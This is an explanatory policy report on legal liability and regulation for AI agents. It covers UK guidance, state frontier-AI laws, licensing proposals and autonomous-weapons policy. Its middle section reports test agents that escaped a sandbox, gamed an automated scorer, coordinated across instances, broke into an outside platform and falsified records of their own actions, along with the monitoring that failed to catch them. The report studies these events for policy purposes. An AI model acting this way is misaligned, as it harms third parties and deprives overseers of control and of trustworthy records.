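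The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges loans, helps make payments or takes investment decisions for consumers. Providing a regulated financial service in Britain without authorisation is a crime, so the agent's maker faces pressure as well as the business that uses it. One agent can also concern several regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the DRCF's example of a retail assistant that could raise questions for all four DRCF regulators.

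### Permissions, approvals, logs and off switches

British guidance mostly describes the result a business must achieve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gave more guidance on design in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but a company that ignores it is still subject to ordinary law. In the United States, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they may do.

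| | Britain (CMA) | Singapore | NIST concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Consider what the agent will do and what data it needs | Give the agent only the tools and data its task requires | Attach specific permissions to the agent's own identity |
| Human approval | Experienced staff regularly review its work | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions | Link the agent's authority to the person who delegated it |
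| Logs | Monitor results, in no set format | Record and monitor the agent's actions | Keep records that are hard to alter and show who authorised what |
| Stopping the agent | Correct faults quickly | Be able to take a faulty agent offline | Withdraw its credentials |

NIST's paper considers adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another on a person's behalf without knowing the person's password. A shop's refund agent could work like this:

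1. The shop gives the agent its own account, so that its actions don't appear under an employee's name.
2. When a customer starts a chat, the agent receives a token, a temporary digital pass. The token lasts 15 minutes and covers that customer's orders and refunds of up to £100.
3. The payment system checks the token before each refund. It sends larger refunds to a member of staff.
4. The system logs the agent's account, the customer and the action.
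5. If something goes wrong, an administrator closes the account. The agent can get no new tokens, and the old ones expire within 15 minutes.

Minimal permissions work well for an agent with a narrow job. NIST asks in its paper how to set them for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, which is much harder. An assistant that might book a flight, email a colleague or edit a spreadsheet needs broad access to be useful.

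Singapore can revise a voluntary framework at any time, but an identity standard would be harder to change once thousands of websites and payment systems accepted it, much like the telephone jack that followed *Carterfone*.

### One mistake, 4,000 customers

Suppose a British online retailer with a turnover of £60 million uses an agent to handle refunds. A software firm built the agent on an American developer's general-purpose model. Customers who change their minds have 14 days from delivery to cancel and another 14 days after cancelling to send the goods back. The agent wrongly applies the first deadline to returns and rejects every parcel sent more than 14 days after delivery. In two months it handles 50,000 requests and wrongly refuses refunds to 4,000 customers, averaging £45 each and totalling £180,000.

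The controls described above might not catch a refusal, because it moves no money, so it stays under the £100 limit and doesn't look like a high-stakes action. If the retailer had kept its logs for the full two months, they would help it find the affected customers afterwards.

The retailer is clearly responsible. It owes each customer a refund whether or not anyone was careless, and the CMA could fine it up to £6 million, though a fine would probably be much lower if the retailer found the error itself and paid everyone back. It could hardly claim the error was difficult to find, because with 8 per cent of decisions wrong, someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. The reviewer would have to know the rules to recognise it, but the CMA uses refunds as an example and tells businesses to check time limits.

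Air Canada tried a different defence in a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

English law would probably reject it too. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how existing law applies to unintended harm. They wrote this statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology. It is not binding, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* If they adopt this one, its reasoning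 will become precedent and be much harder to change.

According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. This also limits the CMA's comparison with employees. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, but nobody can be liable in this way for an AI system. The difference doesn't affect the refund customers, because the retailer has broken its own obligations to them, but a stranger harmed by the agent would generally have to show that the company itself was careless or had adopted the agent's statement as its own.

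The software firm's liability depends mainly on its contract with the retailer. If correcting the mistake costs £300,000 and the contract caps the firm's liability at a year's fees of £50,000, the retailer bears the other £250,000. The UKJT thinks that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care to people their products affect. But English courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the customers would do better to pursue the retailer.

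The model's developer is the least exposed to liability. According to SCL, the UKJT expects developers of general-purpose models to face less liability when harm comes from unforeseeable or inadequately tested uses. A refund agent that nobody tested on late parcels is one such use. The people using the system are unlikely to be liable either. The customers did nothing wrong, and if an employee had carelessly given the agent the wrong deadline, the retailer would normally be liable for the employee's mistake.

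### The gap around model developers

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), an analysis for Just Security, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers. These gaps do little harm in the refund example as long as the retailer can pay. If it goes bankrupt, its customers have to claim alongside its other creditors and probably have no claim against the companies that built the agent.

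A fault shared by many agents is a more serious problem. If an update to a model causes the agents of 500 retailers to make the same mistake, each retailer is responsible to its own customers. The developer may owe those customers nothing, although it could correct the fault for everyone with one change. The possibility that retailers will switch to another model gives the developer some reason to be careful, but switching takes time, and the retailers may not know that the model caused the mistake. The DRCF calls the difficulty of dividing responsibility among a model provider, a system provider and a deployer the "many hands problem".

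Developers should not necessarily pay for all the harm an AI system causes. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate. Holding only the developer liable makes little sense in that case, because the doctor is well placed to prevent the harm.

### Existing law or strict liability

Those who would rely on existing law argue that AI is less unusual than it looks. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. He favours targeted refinements over an overhaul, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Under one such refinement, in force in California since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). A Stanford white paper, described by Lee,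 Ryan and colleagues (2026) in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, likewise argues that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts say US law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Lawsuits over agents that broke into companies' systems during tests may help settle whether it does.

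For ordinary commercial mistakes, the main objection to existing law is that few people sue over £45. If 2 per cent of the refused customers sued and won, the retailer would pay out £3,600 and keep £176,400. England has no general procedure for suing on behalf of consumers who haven't signed up to a claim, so enforcement depends largely on whether a regulator notices.

Strict liability would let a victim claim without proving that anyone was careless. Britain has had it for defective products since 1987, but the UKJT concludes that it typically covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until January 14, 2027, proposes extending it to software and AI systems, however the customer receives them. In exceptionally difficult cases, a court could presume that a product was defective unless the defendant showed otherwise.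 The commission, which advises on law reform, expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

The EU has revised its product liability directive to cover standalone software and make defects easier to prove, as Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* describes. Northern Ireland is due to apply the directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A person injured by faulty software in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim than someone with the same injury in London.

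None of this would help the refund customers. The 1987 Act covers injury and certain property damage. The commission proposes adding psychiatric harm and lost data, but not refused refunds. Strict liability suits an agent that controls a boiler or a car much better than one that answers emails.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants legal changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The usual objection is that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful products by making them pay for harm that users could more easily prevent. Weil's case is strongest where only the developer can find or fix the fault, as with the update that affected 500 retailers.

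### Insurance, registration and human decisions

Compulsory insurance would compensate customers even when the retailer is bankrupt. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim of an accident first, then can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would spare customers from working out whether the retailer, the software firm or the developer was at fault.

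The main problem for insurers is that agents built on the same model can fail together. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing £300,000, an insurer will pay an average of £30 million a year. If their failures are unrelated, it will pay about 100 claims in a typical year. If one faulty model affects them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe £3 billion at once. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from a US advocacy group, finds limits to each of the liability approaches it considers and recommends studying how to combine them. Insurance would fit well with strict liability, for example, because it would ensure that a liable company could pay.

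*Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) describes what a registration framework for agents could look like, and Senator Warner's draft bill would register the companies that provide them. A register would help a victim who can't tell whose agent caused the harm. But the refund customers already know which retailer refused them, and a fraudster would not register. Registering individual agents would also be difficult, because a company can start thousands and delete them within hours.

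Legislators could instead reserve some decisions for people. France restricted automated decisions in 1978, and the GDPR now limits decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit online. Britain loosened its version in 2025, although people can still ask for a human to review a significant decision. The principle has lasted for almost fifty years, but it probably doesn't cover a decision as small as refusing a £45 refund.

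A list of reserved actions could include refund refusals, but somebody would then have to review them. At two minutes each, checking all 50,000 of the retailer's requests would take about 28 hours of work a day. If the agent refuses 15 per cent of requests, checking only the refusals would take about four hours a day. One person could do that, but a reviewer who sees 125 refusals a day, each with a confident explanation from the agent, may start approving the refusals without looking up the deadline.

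## Legal limits on frontier developers after the 2026 agent break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. Unlike the refund agent, which did badly at a job a business had given it, these agents were not being used by any customer, so rules for businesses that put agents to work were of little help. Prosecutors and legislators had to consider what a company owes to outsiders while it is still building a model.

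### The break-ins

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. In a technical report published in August, it says it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents began reaching the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of this activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

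METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face says the agents were trying to get the test's answers and accessed five customer datasets.

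OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made some fixes and resumed testing two days later.

Other developers had similar problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

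### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

Bonta relies on two old, general areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights a whole community shares.

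He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also wants penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the total would be only

80 × 2 × 2,500 = 400,000 dollars

But California courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for distributing many thousands of misleading marketing materials.

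The two sides may also disagree about when OpenAI knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity itself on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on July 16, without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In either version, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the attack before it ended, which was by July 13.

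An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI gave his investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

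The claim about misleading promises is fairly conventional, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is harder to predict. A California appeals court accepted a similar claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioids in 2021. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company doesn't interfere with a public right. Bonta replies that anything connected to the internet could be attacked next. If he wins, a judge could end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models, which no American statute now provides for.

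### Three state laws on frontier AI

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, California's 2025 law specifically for the most advanced AI models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow SB 53 closely.

All three laws apply to frontier models, which California defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. That is about 17 times the compute needed for the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state.

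The California column below comes from the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and from the law firm O'Melveny. The New York column comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The Illinois column comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

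| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief |
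| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois start date is less certain than the others. The Paypers gives the beginning of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the duty to publish a framework in January 2028 as well.

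These penalties are small for the companies, since a million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any developer above the 500-million-dollar threshold. New York's legislature had originally approved penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first offence and 30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

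In July 2026 only California's law was in force. It defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

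A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near a billion dollars, so deception is the only remaining criterion the incident might meet.

Given METR's evidence, the deception category arguably applies. The agents researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and they succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR checked, always on a small scale. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its security staff, and that small falsifications don't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

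The statute also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exception covers the test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned targets and did not expect the agents' deception.

The state agreed with OpenAI. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But METR did not publish its findings about falsified records until August 26, so the official may not have known about them.

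New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result. New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's four kinds of incident, listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, are close to California's.

Suppose the attack had counted and all three laws had been in force. The deadlines would have depended on when the clock started:

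| Possible start of the clock | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|
| July 5: staff find that agents control an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 19: OpenAI detects further suspicious activity | July 22 | August 3 |
| July 20: OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, so it would have met every deadline in the last two rows. In the first row, a report due on July 8 would have reached New York and Illinois three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face, but California's deadline would have been a week too late.

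Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face. SB 53 keeps reports confidential and lets California officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and state agencies, but it doesn't mention warning potential victims. It also doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to stop a test.

### Changing the definition, and checking what developers say

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models being trained or tested. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which was a warning of it.

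State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI also opposed the bill.

California's definition of an incident is now harder to correct because other states copied it. If California adds break-ins during testing, New York and Illinois will still have the old wording until they change it too. New York may find that easiest because its new AI office can make rules. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, starting by January 1, 2027, but the review doesn't have to consider the definition of an incident.

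From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor must report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, its internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, but an annual audit could easily have come months later.

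METR wants independent investigations of the causes of serious incidents. Investigators would examine which safeguards were active, whether agents worked together or deceived people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full investigation could take weeks or months. US air-crash investigators can demand records by law, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation and could redact any non-public information. METR says its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

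### Federal access before release

In June 2026, a month before the attack, the federal government tried to control the release of new models through an executive order. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic the same month made the framework look less voluntary. The department's June 12 letter relied on export controls, which can apply inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there can count as an export. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and restored them on July 1, the day after the department relented. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

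Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems right, since a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight will find it hard to refuse a request. According to The Information, the administration was still declining to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet.

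The system is fast, and the government can adjust it as it learns. But the same official makes a decision and judges whether it was fair, and courts have little role in export controls. The system also would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Should Congress override the states?

The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Any AI law it passes will need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

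One proposal is federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, through lawsuits and reduced broadband funding, but only Congress can override them outright. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

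Supporters of a national standard want developers to follow one set of rules instead of as many as fifty. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation is the better way to deal with the training that caused the OpenAI incident. The burden of different state laws is modest for now, because a developer can meet every ordinary deadline by sending all three states a report within 72 hours. The burden would grow if California limited how companies may train their models, as some of its legislators proposed in December.

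The case against preemption is that states have acted while Congress hasn't. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt, arguing that states must be free to apply existing laws and write new ones (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Three years is also a long time in this field. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow by a factor of

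2⁶ = 64

before the states could act again.

The draft's wording might not preempt California's lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute it relies on apply to every kind of business. SB 53, which requires developers to report incidents, is much more likely to be preempted. Preemption could therefore remove that duty while still allowing lawsuits after an incident.

OpenAI favours what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass compatible laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also wants mandatory national safety standards with a mechanism for pausing development. Congress could get much of the benefit of uniform rules without barring states from passing their own laws, because California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. New York's law has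 a similar provision, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Formal licensing

Under a licensing law, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing a model, or perhaps before training or testing one. Compared with the present system, such a law could offer published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also apply to every developer. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. A licence requirement would remove that difficulty, at least within the United States.

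Licensing could also protect the largest developers, because they can afford a costly application more easily than a start-up can. A revenue threshold would help small companies but would also exempt any that had a dangerous model. The regulator would also need expert staff and would depend heavily on what applicants told it.

The hardest choice is when to require the licence. A licence required only for release would not have covered the July attack, and neither would the executive order. American drug law applies earlier, since a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. A similar rule could require a developer to show that its sandbox was secure before it tested a model's hacking skills. But AI developers test constantly and change their models during training, so a 30-day wait before every test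 would give them a reason to test less, which would make the models more dangerous. Approving the testing facility once and inspecting it regularly would be more practical.

### Limits on AI that builds better AI

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable ones, which then do the same. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Supporters of a ban worry that each generation could arrive before anyone had finished testing the last one. Sneha Revanur, who leads the advocacy group Encode AI Action, compared the practice to Russian roulette.

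Deciding what to ban is difficult because developers already use AI to write code, find bugs and generate training data. A broad ban would outlaw much of this ordinary work, but a company could evade a narrow one by keeping a person nominally in charge.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would limit computing resources. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it would also require more transparency from frontier developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes proportional limits on the compute developers may use for AI research, minimum spending on safety, and a delay before they may use a new model to build the next one. The government could also slow or cap the growth of capabilities.

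Inspectors can measure compute more easily than they can judge who had an idea. But a limit set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more research as the company grows. Under a 20 per cent limit (an invented figure), a developer with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for research, and 200,000 after doubling its fleet. Better algorithms would also let it do more research with the same number of chips. Companies would have a reason to classify research as something else, such as product testing.

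Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, endorses the bill despite concerns about how well the state would carry it out. He thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that waiting for Congress is no longer realistic. His argument depends on that timeline, which would leave legislators no time to see how a milder law works. If he is wrong about it, California could slow useful research or drive it to other states without much gain in safety.

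### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Supporters of a ban argue that fines and lawsuits only work if somebody is left to bring them. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. In July, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for a goal as trivial as a better test score, so supporters can reasonably ask what far more capable agents would do.

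Critics think the bill would reach well beyond superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The precursor traits are hard to write into law because a broad list would ban useful products, but if Congress waits for a system that is clearly superintelligent, the ban will come too late.

An American ban also wouldn't bind anyone abroad. Lehane says that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, and that defenders will need superior models to resist attacks that use them. Wiener points out that anyone can already download capable models. But a model that can help with hacking today is not a superintelligence. Foreign developers also catch up partly by training on the outputs of American models, so their progress would probably slow if American progress stopped,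 though nobody knows by how much.

Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in January. If it passed, Congress could later lift the pause with another vote. The new department would probably last longer than the pause, because it would have its own staff and budget, and officials with a reason to defend its authority.

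## Limits on autonomous weapons

No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main US limit on them is a Defense Department policy. The department can rewrite that policy, and in June 2026 the president told it to do so. By then, Anthropic had tried to set its own limit through a contract with the Pentagon. In November, diplomats in Geneva tried and failed to start negotiating a limit for every country.

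### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). To engage a target means to attack it.

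Suppose a soldier sees a tank on a screen and locks a missile onto it. The missile steers itself, but the soldier chose the tank, so the weapon is only semi-autonomous. If the soldier instead sends a drone to patrol ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any tank it recognises, the drone is autonomous because nobody chose the particular tank.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each attack, because a commander can exercise that judgment earlier by deciding where to send the drone, for how long and against what. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the phrase as unclear as it had been in the original 2012 directive.

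The wording is vague for a practical reason. If a ship detects a missile three kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, its crew has ten seconds to respond, so a gun that fires automatically may be the only defence. But the phrase could also cover an operator who supervises 60 attack drones, each of which proposes a target every ten minutes. That operator would also have ten seconds for each decision, but the hurry would be much harder to justify.

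The patrol drone would need senior approval from the U.S. Department of Defense twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would all have to agree. Before the army could field it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman would have to agree. The department also expects evidence that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. Supervised guns that defend ships and bases from incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review.

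Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict the review is. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or the department had waived the review, which the deputy secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA.

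In a June 5 memorandum, President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to review and update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. There is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 directive still appears to apply.

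Ninety days is a short time for this work. The 2023 revision was the first major update in more than a decade, according to Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or gave operators less room for judgment. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If they became law, the department could not change them by itself.

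### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance,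 it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the department cannot do without a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

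Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract.

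### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in March (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

| | Lin's court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
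|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | A 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Contractors may do other business with Anthropic, and the government-wide ban is blocked | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems |

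Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but she objected to the punishment. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied on its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. In Lin's view, the Constitution does not allow such broad penalties for criticism.

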